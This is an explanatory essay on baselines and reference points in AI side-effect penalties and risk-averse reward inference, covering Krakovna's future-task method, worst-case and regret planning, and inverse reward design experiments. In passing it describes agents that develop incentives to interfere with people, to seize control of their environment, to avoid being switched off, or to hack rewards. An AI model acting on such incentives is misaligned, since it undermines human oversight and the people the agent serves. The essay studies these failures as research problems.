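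The proof covers only an agent with no current task. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that it also doesn't show how the auxiliary reward ranks other policies once a task leads the agent to depart from the default. Krakovna agreed that the definition needs work on this point.

The other gap is chance. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. Suppose random events affect the real agent and the reference agent independently. If the real agent does nothing, each vase survives 90% of the time, but both survive only 81% of the time. If it blocks the person, both survive 90% of the time, so it again has an incentive to interfere. The incentive disappears if both agents face the same random events, because the reference agent's vase then breaks in exactly the cases where blocking would have helped. A simulator can arrange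 this by reusing its random seed, but the paper leaves open how to do it anywhere else.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grids. One grid tests for interference. In it, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an unrelated goal. It can go straight there or take a longer path and push the sushi off the belt. The other grids test for side effects, such as breaking a vase or getting a box stuck in a corner.

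Some agents computed the value of future tasks exactly, and others estimated it with a small neural network. The figures are averages per episode after training. The last column comes from a puzzle in which the agent collects two coins with two boxes in the way.

| Auxiliary reward | Interference with sushi | Side effects: vase | Side effects: box | Side effects: coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
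| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The agent with no auxiliary reward left the sushi alone because it got no reward for interfering, so the safety measure had created the interference. The baseline removed all of the interference for the exact agents and most of it for the learned ones. The agent that valued returning to the start also left the sushi alone, but Krakovna said on AXRP that this was an artefact. That agent could never get back to the starting state, so its auxiliary reward was always zero.

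The side-effect columns are the same with and without the baseline, but this doesn't show whether a baseline makes an agent less careful in a world that changes by itself. Nothing in the side-effect grids moves unless the agent moves it, so the default outcome is the starting state. Only the sushi grid tests interference, and in it the agent has a "stay put" action and the event it might prevent is something a person wants.

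### When people's choices are evidence

A defender of the reward posterior can reply that the sushi agent fails because its prior doesn't account for people. Someone who reaches for food probably wants to eat it, and an agent that learned from this would let them.

The two-state example shows how much evidence that would take. Suppose that eating is worth 2 more than not eating to a person who wants the sandwich eaten, and 2 less to a person who wants it kept. Under the usual model of human choice, with a reliability of 1, the first person reaches for it about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. Each reach the agent sees multiplies the odds that the person wants the sandwich eaten by about 7.4. Starting from even odds, two reaches bring the odds to about 55 to 1, and three bring them to about 400 to 1, past the threshold of 100 to 1. If the difference in value were 5 instead of 2, one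 reach would be enough. The reply therefore holds for the sandwich, and the agent needs no baseline to leave it alone.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, though they doubt that human oversight alone would reliably teach it to avoid side effects. On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that a measure of impact probably can't be useful unless it accounts for what people value.

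*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the reply. Its agent receives a reward for how well others can do, averaged over a probability distribution of what they might value. In one experiment, two agents needed the same key to enter a factory. When the first agent gave the other's reward no weight, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. With a weight just above 0.011 and no default policy, the first agent returned the key, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other's to −33.

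Another experiment is less favourable to the reply. One agent, the gardener, has a garden on the shortest route to an exit and loses 20 points when anyone walks through it. When the acting agent gave the gardener's reward a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. The acting agent had not caused the third agent's walk and could have reached the exit without blocking it. The fence was therefore interference, even though the acting agent knew exactly what everyone wanted. Whether people would welcome the fence depends on how much they want the agent to settle conflicts between them, which a distribution over each person's values doesn't specify.

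Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried to make an agent that avoids harming others without setting out to help them. The agent needed some state to compare with to tell harm from a failure to help, so they brought back a baseline. They capped each possible value function at its value in the starting state, so the agent gained nothing by making anyone better off. In a test with a doll that several agents wanted to play with, an agent without the cap moved the doll closer to most of them. The capped agent left it where it was, because moving it would have made one of them worse off.

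### Events nobody chose

The sandwich is an easy case for the Bayesian reply because a person decides to eat it, but nobody decides that snow will melt or that the tide will wash away a sandcastle. People's behaviour can still be evidence when they could have intervened and chose not to. A family that watches the tide come in without building a wall probably doesn't mind losing the castle. But people who can't stop an event will behave in much the same way whether or not they want it stopped, so their behaviour leaves the posterior about equal to the prior.

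People's choices are therefore least informative about events that only the agent can stop. A patient agent has a reason to act even if it assigns only a small prior probability to someone wanting things kept as they are in the future. In a note added to the AXRP transcript, Krakovna warns that an agent with an interference incentive may try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and to prevent people from eliminating options.

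A defender could add to the prior a general assumption that the ordinary course of events tends to suit people, even when nobody chose it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, and they also illustrate the idea with a numerical model. In the model, the world moves around a 48-by-48 grid, and people have been pushing it towards a state they like and will keep doing so. Without an agent, the future is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good starting point and about 3.7 from further improvement. A future unrelated to people's preferences is worth 0 on average. These numbers only illustrate the argument, because the model assumes that people improve things.

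An agent with that assumption in its prior might well leave the tide alone. But to apply the assumption, it has to predict what will happen if it doesn't intervene, so it would still be using a default course of events, but as evidence about preferences instead of as a filter on what it caused.

These two uses lead to different behavior when there is an accident. If a person elbows a vase off a table, an agent that infers preferences has good reason to catch it, because the person plainly didn't want it to fall. The future-task agent has no such reason, since the vase would have broken by default. A reader raised a similar worry under *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her forum name, asking whether an impact measure should treat good and bad defaults differently. Krakovna replied that a baseline represents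 what happens by default, not what ought to happen.

On this view, a designer who wants the agent to catch falling vases has to make that part of its task. The baseline only stops the auxiliary reward from giving the agent that job and many others that nobody asked for. This is a good reason for a filter, but it also means that designers can't use the filter to set how helpful an agent should be.

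### What a stated default costs

Someone still has to say what the default is, and "do nothing" often has no clear meaning. A reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that doing nothing seems a bad default for a self-driving car. The car doesn't have to follow the default, but if the default ends in a crash, the reference agent can't complete any future task. The filter then removes every task, so the auxiliary reward no longer gives the real car any reason to be careful. Using the agent's starting state as the default doesn't always help either. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

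A default can be something other than inaction. Marklund and colleagues use a world with no agent deployed as their default, and they discuss a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the default is an agent that always delegates to a human. For the car, either default could mean that the human keeps driving, which is a much more sensible comparison than a car with nobody at the wheel. But the agent would then have to predict how the human would have driven.

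The designer also has to decide when the default begins. If it restarts after every action, the agent has no reason to undo the delayed effects of its earlier actions, as with the open door. Krakovna's post gives a more serious case, in which a moving car has no incentive to brake for a pedestrian at a red light because hitting the pedestrian is already the default outcome. The future-task method avoids this by running its default from the beginning. Over a long deployment, however, the agent compares the world with one in which it has done nothing for months or years, and that world becomes less and less relevant. Krakovna suggested on AXRP restarting the default whenever the agent completes part of its task, but she called this ad hoc and said there may be no elegant answer.

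Running the default from the beginning also allows offsetting, as when the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent this by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

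They also worry about environments in which small actions have large and unpredictable effects. If an agent's movements alter the weather, almost anything it does will take the world far from the default. A heavy penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, and a light one might not prevent real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, instead of comparing two particular histories. An agent that does nothing would pass this test even in a random environment. But so would an agent that always protects the vase from a clumsy visitor and then breaks it itself one time in ten, if the visitor would have broken it equally often.

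## The case that cautious planning brings a reference point back

A designer who decides not to state a default still has to choose how the agent plans with its reward posterior. If the agent averages over the posterior, unknown constants in the reward hypotheses cancel, and much of the case against baselines depends on that cancellation. But when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a robot to avoid lava, they used worst-case planning because averaging would have discarded the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. In an appendix, they write, "Rewards need a reference point," and explain that worst-case planning may work badly unless the planner has something to compare each plan with.

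### Why the robot plans for the worst case

A robot that averages over possible rewards may still drive into the lava. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's lead author, explained to AXRP (2021) that averaging gives unfamiliar terrain its average value under the prior. If the prior is symmetric, the robot considers the lava as likely to carry it to its goal, like a magic carpet, as to destroy it. The two possibilities cancel out, so the robot treats the lava as a neutral shortcut.

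Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion as a way to use the knowledge that some unfamiliar things are catastrophic, which the prior leaves out. The paper used a symmetric Gaussian prior, a choice he attributed to laziness. A prior with a long tail on the bad side would represent this knowledge directly, but the designer would have to specify the tail. A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to bad possibilities without anyone having to specify how bad or how likely they are. But the robot also avoids good things it doesn't recognize, such as a giant pot of gold.

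The planner draws a set of weight vectors w_i from the posterior and picks the trajectory ξ that does best under the worst of them:

max over ξ of [ min over i of w_i · φ(ξ) ]

A stricter version finds the worst weight vector separately at each step and adds up the results. Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar kinds of ground. One hypothesis values them at +1 and −1, and another at −1 and +1. The whole path is worth 0 under either hypothesis, but the step-by-step worst case is −2.

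### How the zero changes the choice

Suppose a worst-case planner must choose between two plans, a and b. Hypothesis 1 values a at 1 and b at 4, while hypothesis 2 values a at 0 and b at −1. The worst case is 0 for a and −1 for b, so the planner picks a. Adding 5 to both values under hypothesis 2 leaves that hypothesis favouring a by 1, but the worst case becomes 1 for a and 4 for b, so the planner picks b.

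To make the hypotheses comparable, the designer can subtract the value of some reference from each. The table gives each plan's value under hypothesis 1 and then under hypothesis 2:

| Reference | Plan a | Plan b | Worst case picks | Average picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 4, −1 | a | b |
| Plan a | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | a | b |
| Plan b | −3, 1 | 0, 0 | b | b |
| Best plan under each hypothesis | −3, 0 | 0, −1 | b | b |

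The average column uses even odds, and b leads by 1 in every row. The last row shows regret, or how far a plan falls short of the best plan available under the same hypothesis.

In the second and third rows, as in general, the reference plan is worth zero under every hypothesis, so its worst case is zero. Another plan can beat it only if it is better under every hypothesis the planner considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point with two actions. If the designer shifts the features so that the second action's are all zero, the agent will choose that action unless the first scores higher under every weight vector in the posterior. They call this clearly undesirable, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary. A strict worst-case planner also ignores how probable each hypothesis is, so one that measured from a would stay with a even if hypothesis 1 had a probability of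 99%.

The vase example is just as sensitive to an arbitrary zero. The robot's third feature counts broken vases and has a weight of 0 or −10, so the direct path is worth −6 at worst and the detour is worth 2. If the designer had counted unbroken vases instead, with a weight of 0 or 10, the direct path would be worth 4 under both hypotheses and the detour would be worth 2 or 12. The worst case would then favour the direct path, 4 to 2, and the cautious robot would break the vase, even though Alice's possible preferences are the same. For a robot that averages over the hypotheses, the direct path leads by 1 with either way of counting.

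Other rules share this problem with worst-case planning. Constants cancel in an average because it treats a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 alike, and rules that treat them differently can bring the reference back. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use one such rule when they cap each value function at its value in the starting state. They still average, but only losses count. Suppose a rule of this kind is applied to the two plans at even odds. If it measures from a, b averages −0.5, so a ranks higher. If it measures from b, a averages −1.5, so b ranks higher.

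Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he needed a long time to work out why. The cause was that the evidence doesn't determine the constant in each reward function, so the sampling algorithm lets it vary at random. On the lava maps, for example, every square has exactly one type of terrain, so adding 5 to the weight of every type makes each square worth 5 more. Over a fixed number of steps, this leaves the best path unchanged. But when the planner looks for the worst reward function in the sample, its choice often depends more on the constants than on how the functions reward different terrain.

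Hadfield-Menell first suggested that the constants also cause problems for averages. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that they should cancel even with ten samples, and Hadfield-Menell conceded that Filan might be right. For the worst case, the remedy was to specify a point on which all the reward functions agree, which also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell thought that a designer who wants an agent to behave differently when it doesn't know what to do has to specify that behavior, because the agent can't work it out for itself.

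### Three choices of reference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of making the sampled reward functions comparable. The simplest gives the robot's starting state a value of zero under every function. If the functions disagree widely about everything else, every way of leaving that state has a bad worst case, so the robot tries to stay where it is.

Another option uses the training feature counts, the average counts the robot would produce by following the proxy reward in the training environment. A path with those counts is worth zero under every hypothesis, so an unsure robot tries to match them. If its training path crossed seven squares of dirt and three of grass, it looks for a path with about the same mixture and no lava.

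The last option subtracts a different number for each weight vector:

c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) dξ

This is the logarithm of the normalizing constant in a standard model of behaviour, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. After the subtraction, a trajectory's score is the logarithm of its probability under w_i. The planner therefore compares each trajectory's lowest probability under any hypothesis and picks the trajectory for which this is highest. If a and b are the only plans, hypothesis 1 gives them probabilities of about 5% and 95%, and hypothesis 2 gives them about 73% and 27%. The lowest probability is 5% for a and 27% for b, so the planner picks b.

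This option has no fixed place or path to fall back on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it loosely as controlling for the total amount of reward available. The best trajectories contribute most to the integral, so c_i is often close to the value of the best trajectory. The planner then behaves much like one that minimizes regret.

Before their main experiment, they compared the three references on the lava maps, each with both versions of the worst case. Taking the worst case step by step made the biggest difference and was much more robust than taking it over whole paths. They suspect this is because of how the reward functions are sampled. A planner that works step by step can take the worst value of lava from one sampled reward function and the worst value of grass from another, while a planner that evaluates whole paths needs a single sample that captures the worst value of every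 type of terrain.

The choice of reference also mattered a lot, and the training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues believe this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like those it knew despite the lava. The composition of the maps supports this explanation. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass was the same. On mostly unfamiliar terrain, a robot might find no path close to its training counts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right reference to depend on the situation and leave the question to future work.

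They used this comparison to choose the planner for the main experiment. The robot that avoided lava in that experiment used a reference point its designers had picked because it worked on maps of that kind.

### How a penalty on change reappears

A short calculation connects these references to the baselines in explicit side-effect penalties. Suppose the posterior over the weights has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. A plan with feature counts φ, measured from reference counts c, has the reward w·(φ − c). The mean of this reward is μ·(φ − c), and its variance is (φ − c)ᵀΣ(φ − c). A mean-variance planner, a common kind of risk-averse planner, subtracts k times the variance from the mean, so it maximizes

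μ·(φ − c) − k(φ − c)ᵀΣ(φ − c)

The term μ·c is the same for every plan, so the reference drops out of the first part, just as it does for an agent that averages. It remains in the second part, which penalizes squared distance from c. The whole expression has the form of an explicit penalty, R_spec − λ·d(s, b), with the mean reward in place of the written reward, k in place of the penalty weight λ, and c in place of the baseline b.

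Suppose the weight on lava has a variance of 1 and k is 1. If the reference path contains no lava, the penalty for crossing two squares of lava is 2² = 4. If the reference path contains two squares of lava and the robot is just as unsure about lava, there is no penalty for crossing two squares, and the penalty for avoiding lava altogether is 4.

Conditional value at risk, which is the average over a fixed worst share of cases, gives a similar result. If the posterior is normal, the average of the worst 5% lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance above, so the planner again penalizes distance from c, but without squaring it.

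The posterior does add something that an explicit penalty lacks, because Σ determines which differences from the reference are penalised. If Alice's behaviour has revealed how much she cares about vases, the variance of that weight is small, and so is the penalty on changes to vases. Σ can also capture patterns that a designer would be unlikely to list. Suppose two sensors always agreed during training, so the robot knows the sum of their weights but not how much belongs to each. If each weight has a variance of 1, their covariance is −1, and the penalty on counts that differ from the reference by x and y is k(x − y)². The robot is therefore penalised only for going where the sensors disagree.

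Hadfield-Menell drew a related contrast on AXRP. A penalty on lost reachability keeps a robot out of lava only if entering it makes other states harder to reach. A robot with a reward posterior can avoid lava just because the objective didn't specify whether lava is good or bad. So the distance measure can come from the evidence, but the formula still needs the reference point c.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) makes this connection exact for a strict worst case. The paper adapts LPAL, an older method for learning from demonstrations, which seeks the policy that does best relative to the demonstrator under the worst possible reward. In the adapted version, the reward's feature weights can be any positive or negative numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The worst reward then puts all its weight on the feature where the agent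 differs most from the demonstrator, with whichever sign makes the difference a loss. If the agent's feature counts differ from the demonstrator's by 0, 2 and −1, its score is −2. The best possible score is 0, which the agent gets by matching the demonstrator's counts exactly, so an agent that knows nothing about the reward and plans for the worst case can do no better than copy its reference.

The baselines' failures can return in the same way. Let c be the starting state of a room in which a toy train is running, and suppose the agent is unsure whether the train's position matters. As the train moves, the features depart from c and the penalty grows, so the agent has an incentive to stop the train. Unlike an agent with a fixed penalty, it can lose this incentive by learning that nobody minds where the train is. Until then, it has the interference incentive that makes the starting state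 a poor baseline. The comparison on the lava maps could not reveal this problem because the terrain never changed.

A planner can also have a reference that nobody wrote down. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested planners on 12-by-12 grids while the agent was still learning the reward by asking questions. A program that knew the true reward answered them in place of a person. Two of the planners subtracted the variance of each square's reward from its average, with k set to 1 or 100. Their formula has no c, but the variance of w·φ is φᵀΣφ, which is the expression above with c set to zero. The reference is therefore a square with no features, whether or not the map contains one.

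Of the four planners tested, the one with k = 1 offered the best trade-off between reward and certainty. The agent with k = 100 preferred to stay near its starting square, as did an agent that planned for the worst of 100 samples. Liampas warns of "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays in squares it considers safe. With a heavy enough penalty, it might choose a harmful action because it was certain of the reward.

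### An ambiguous demonstration

Brown and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the reference changed. Their method scores a plan by a weighted average of its mean result over the posterior and its conditional value at risk. A designer can define the result as the plan's total reward, or as that total minus the demonstrator's, which they call baseline regret.

The experiment used a small grid with red squares, white squares and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white squares and ended at the exit. It suggested that white was better than red and that leaving was good, but it didn't show how bad red was. It also didn't cover the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and looked at the worst 5% of cases.

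With all the weight on those cases, the agent that used total reward took a shortcut through a red square, while the agent that used baseline regret avoided red completely. As the weight on the average increased, the second agent became more willing to take a shortcut. With all the weight on the average, the two definitions gave the same policy, which also cut through red. Brown and colleagues note that the demonstrator's reward is constant in the averaged part, so it can be left out there.

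A simplified version with two equally likely hypotheses shows where the disagreement comes from. Each white square has a reward of -3 and each red square -4 under the first hypothesis, while the rewards are -1 and -7 under the second. The shortcut has two white squares and one red, the long way has five white squares, and the demonstrator crossed four white squares.

| Route and measure | White is expensive | Red is much worse | Worst case |
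|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, total reward | −10 | −9 | −10 |
| Long way, total reward | −15 | −5 | −15 |
| Shortcut, minus the demonstrator's reward | +2 | −5 | −5 |
| Long way, minus the demonstrator's reward | −3 | −1 | −3 |

When the agent judges a path by total reward, the main danger is that every square carries a large penalty, so it keeps its path short. But if white squares carry a large penalty, the demonstrator incurred it too, and most of it cancels when the agent subtracts the demonstrator's reward. The main remaining danger is that red squares are terrible, a risk the demonstrator never took. Brown and colleagues explain their result in the same way.

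The second agent's behaviour looks more sensible if the demonstrator had a good reason to avoid red. Earlier work in reinforcement learning found regret more appropriate when a good baseline policy is available. If the demonstrator just had no need to cross red, total reward may be the better measure.

Brown and colleagues also considered a factory that can replace the parts of ageing machines or leave them alone, with a prior over the cost of each action. There were no demonstrations to compare the agent with, so they used total reward. The agent that averaged over the prior never replaced any parts, since doing nothing had the lower average cost. The most risk-averse agent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. The zero point is less arbitrary here because the prior is over costs, and a cost of zero is meaningful. But it still comes from the prior,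 which assigns a definite reward level to every hypothesis before the agent has any evidence.

Total reward can also work well when its zero happens to coincide with what the demonstrator did. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movements and tested it on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a target without any evidence about one region of the table, which no demonstration had entered. The weight on being in that region ranged from −1 to +1 in the posterior and was positive on average. An agent that maximized the average reward spent 13.5 steps per episode there, while the risk-averse agent spent 1.7 and stayed on the target slightly longer. (The results varied a lot between episodes.)

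The risk-averse agent used total reward, without subtracting the demonstrators' reward. But the feature was 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and the demonstrators' count for it was 0, so measuring that feature from zero was the same as measuring it from the demonstrators.

In another test by Javed and colleagues, a different reference point could reverse the cautious choice. A robot could drive through a grey region or around it. The region was worth −500 or −40 with a probability of 5% each, 0 with a probability of 20%, 40 with a probability of 30%, and 50 with a probability of 40%. The average is +5, so the risk-neutral robot cut through, while the most cautious robots almost entirely avoided the region. All the hypotheses agreed about the ground outside, so staying there was safe, while entering could lose 500. Suppose we instead used a path through the region as the reference, giving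 it a value of zero under every hypothesis. Ignoring the length of the paths, the worst case for staying outside would be missing a gain of 50, and the worst case for going through would be 0, so a strict worst-case planner would drive through.

### Measuring from the best available plan

A designer can avoid choosing a default, such as a starting state, a demonstrator or a "do nothing" action, by measuring each plan's regret against the best plan under each hypothesis. Adding a constant to every plan's value under one hypothesis raises the best plan's value by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the regret.

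The choice can still depend on what else the agent could do. With only a and b available, the largest regret is 3 for a and 1 for b, so the planner picks b. Adding a plan d, worth −1 under hypothesis 1 and 3 under hypothesis 2, raises the best value under hypothesis 2 from 0 to 3. The largest regret is then 3 for a, 4 for b and 5 for d, so the planner switches from b to a, even though it doesn't use d.

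Regret also depends on the reward's units. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a policy with a regret of 1 under some reward function has a regret of 10 if we multiply that function by ten. With the original two plans, multiplying the values under hypothesis 2 by ten raises b's largest regret to 10, and the planner switches to a. The thesis avoids this by defining a proportional regret, which doesn't change when someone rescales the reward or adds a constant to it. We can think of it as the agent's regret divided by the difference in value between the best and worst possible policies.

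But that guarantee is weak when the agent knows very little. Reversing the sign of a reward function swaps its best and worst policies, so a policy that loses 30% under one loses 70% under the other. If the agent considers both possible and can't learn more, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half. The thesis adds that minimizing worst-case regret is often impossible in any meaningful sense, even when a person may later tell the agent the true reward.

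*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit for agents that know which rewards are possible but have no probabilities for them. The choice with the smallest worst-case loss may still lose too much, and the designer then has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

A more basic difficulty is that minimizing regret needn't make an agent cautious. Suppose the way through the lava takes six steps and the way around takes eight, each step has a reward of −1, and crossing the lava is worth either −10 or +10. Going through is then worth −16 or 4 in total, and going around is worth −8 in both cases. Going through has a regret of 8 if the lava is bad, and going around has a regret of 12 if it is good. A planner that minimizes its largest regret therefore goes through the lava, because it counts a missed gain the same way as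 a loss. If rewards are instead measured relative to a path without lava, such as the way around, going through has a worst case of −8 and going around scores 0, so the robot stays out. This may partly explain why training feature counts did better than the log normalizer, whose offset is close to the value of the best path.

A designer can still get caution without a reference in the planner by making the prior pessimistic. If the lava is bad with probability 0.8, its average value is −6. Going through then averages −12 and going around averages −8, so even a risk-neutral robot goes around, and the constants cancel again. But the prior now contains the judgement that unfamiliar terrain is probably worse than familiar terrain, and the robot needs some way to identify familiar terrain.

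## What the training environment fixes in inverse reward design

A robot that uses inverse reward design learns what counts as familiar from the environment in which the designer tested her proxy reward. The robot treats the proxy's success there as evidence of what she wants. This evidence covers only the choices the robot faced in that environment, so the environment also determines what the robot stays unsure about.

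### From the proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxy rewards that lead to behaviour they truly value in the training environment. To use this assumption, the robot first works out how it would behave in that environment if it followed the proxy w̃. The result is a vector of average feature counts, φ̃. If the designer's true weights are w, she values this behaviour at w·φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her as someone who usually writes a good proxy but sometimes makes mistakes:

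P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better proxy. At β = 0 she would pick at random, and the robot would learn nothing from her choice. The normalizer Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, each with the feature counts it would have produced. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior over the true weights:

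P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The normalizer is there because a proxy is informative only in comparison with its alternatives. A hypothesis under which every path is worth 100 more than the robot thought raises the value of the behaviour that every proxy leads to, not only the designer's, so it gains no probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we conclude that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so.

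The normalizer also takes the most computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each alternative proxy. One shortcut is to use a random sample of proxies. Another is to sum over the paths the robot could take instead of the proxies the designer could write, which turns the problem into ordinary learning from demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, then treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. On this account, a proxy is evidence only about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

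### Training with and without lava

Suppose the robot thinks the true weight on lava is either 0 or −10, with equal probability, and the training map has no lava. The robot's path on that map crosses no lava, whatever proxy the designer writes. Each proxy is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability of −10 stays at 0.5. More generally, any two hypotheses that differ only on lava keep their prior odds. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior on the lava weight equals its prior.

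Now suppose there is also a training map with a four-step route over one square of lava and a six-step detour. Each step has a reward of −1, and β = 1. To keep the sum short, assume the designer chose between two proxies, one for each route, and the robot follows its proxy exactly.

| | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the route over lava | −4 | −14 |
| True value of the detour | −6 | −6 |
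| Probability that she writes the detour proxy | 12% | 99.97% |

If her proxy leads to the detour, the odds on −10 rise by a factor of about 8.4, and its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.89. One observed detour changed the odds by the same factor in the example of Alice and the vase, as we would expect if a proxy counts as a demonstration. If her proxy leads to the route over lava instead, the probability of −10 falls from 0.5 to about 1 in 2,600.

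These figures also depend on which other proxies the designer could have written. If nine in ten of the available proxies led to the detour, she could easily have chosen one without caring about lava, and the probability of −10 would rise only to about 0.65. If only one in ten did, it would rise to about 0.99. The probability also depends on her reliability, β, and is about 0.98 with two proxies and β = 2.

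### What makes terrain familiar

The robot learns about lava only if it could have crossed more or less of it on the training map, and only to the extent that the designer would have cared about the difference. It learns nothing about lava if the lava is behind a wall, because no proxy can lead the robot over it. It also learns nothing if every route crosses exactly one square of lava, because the lava then lowers the value of every route equally and the normalizer cancels the effect.

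Even then, a proxy may reveal only which option is best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that shops for flights. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks a $7 nonstop flight over a $6 overnight flight with a stopover. She never notices that the reward has no penalty for overnight flights, because the penalty for stopovers already rules out the $6 flight. Her proxy shows that she prefers the nonstop flight, but not how she would choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one.

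So a situation can look ordinary and still be new in the relevant sense. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) searched for driving scenarios that would reveal the most about a designer's true reward. One they found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash. A simple measure of difficulty, based on how close the car was to other vehicles and traffic cones, was worse at finding such cases. The objects on that road were all familiar, but earlier scenarios had not settled how the car should trade off the features there.

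The robot also has to decide how much a rare training case should count. Suppose the lava map is one of a hundred training maps, and the two proxies behave identically on the other ninety-nine. The formula used by He and Dragan adds up the rewards from all the maps the designer considered, so the other maps cancel and the probability of −10 still rises to 0.89. But if the robot treats the hundred maps as a single environment with a random starting point, it uses the average reward. The lava map then has a hundredth of the weight, and the probability rises only to about 0.51. The designer wrote the same proxy and tested it on the same maps in both cases, so the choice of formula is an assumption about how closely she studied the lava map.

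Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with rare cases. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse with the wrong goal of reaching the corner usually reaches the cheese too. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. They prove that if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing mazes make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best possible average. Training that only has to get close to the best average may therefore never correct that policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity when goals agree throughout training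 but diverge elsewhere. Inverse reward design lets the robot represent this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

### The same belief, a different plan

Proposition 1 of *Inverse Reward Design* states that shifting all the training features by a constant vector, φ₀, leaves the posterior unchanged. Such a shift can still change what a worst-case planner does. For example, a robot's plan can depend on whether its features count broken or unbroken vases, even when its beliefs are the same.

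Suppose the designer records one less than the number of lava squares, so the route over lava has a count of 0 and the detour has a count of −1. Under the hypothesis that lava has a weight of −10, the two routes are now worth −4 and +4. The detour is still better by 8, so the probability that the weight is −10 is still 0.89. But when the robot plans for the worst case on a similar map, the route over lava is worth −4 under both hypotheses, while the detour is worth −6 under one of them, so the robot drives over the lava. With the original count, the worst cases were −14 for the route over lava and −6 for the detour, so it took the detour.

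The proposition doesn't extend to planning, because planning has no normalizer. On the test map, the shift adds w·φ₀ to the value of every path, and this amount differs between hypotheses.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their main experiment on the lava maps, which they call Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Lava covers 5% of the test maps and is absent from the training maps. They compared a robot that maximized the proxy reward literally with one that inferred a posterior over rewards from the proxy and planned for the worst case. The second robot used either the sample of proxies or the sum over paths as its normalizer. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

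In the two simpler conditions, the robot had features that identified the terrain directly. One condition tested for side effects, using a lava indicator that was always zero in training. The other tested for reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava produced the same reading as grass on the first sensor and the same reading as the target on the second. If its proxy relied on the second sensor, a literal robot might head for the lava. The cautious robot had no evidence about which sensor mattered, so it preferred the real target, where both agreed. In both conditions, the robot that inferred a posterior entered lava less often than the literal one.

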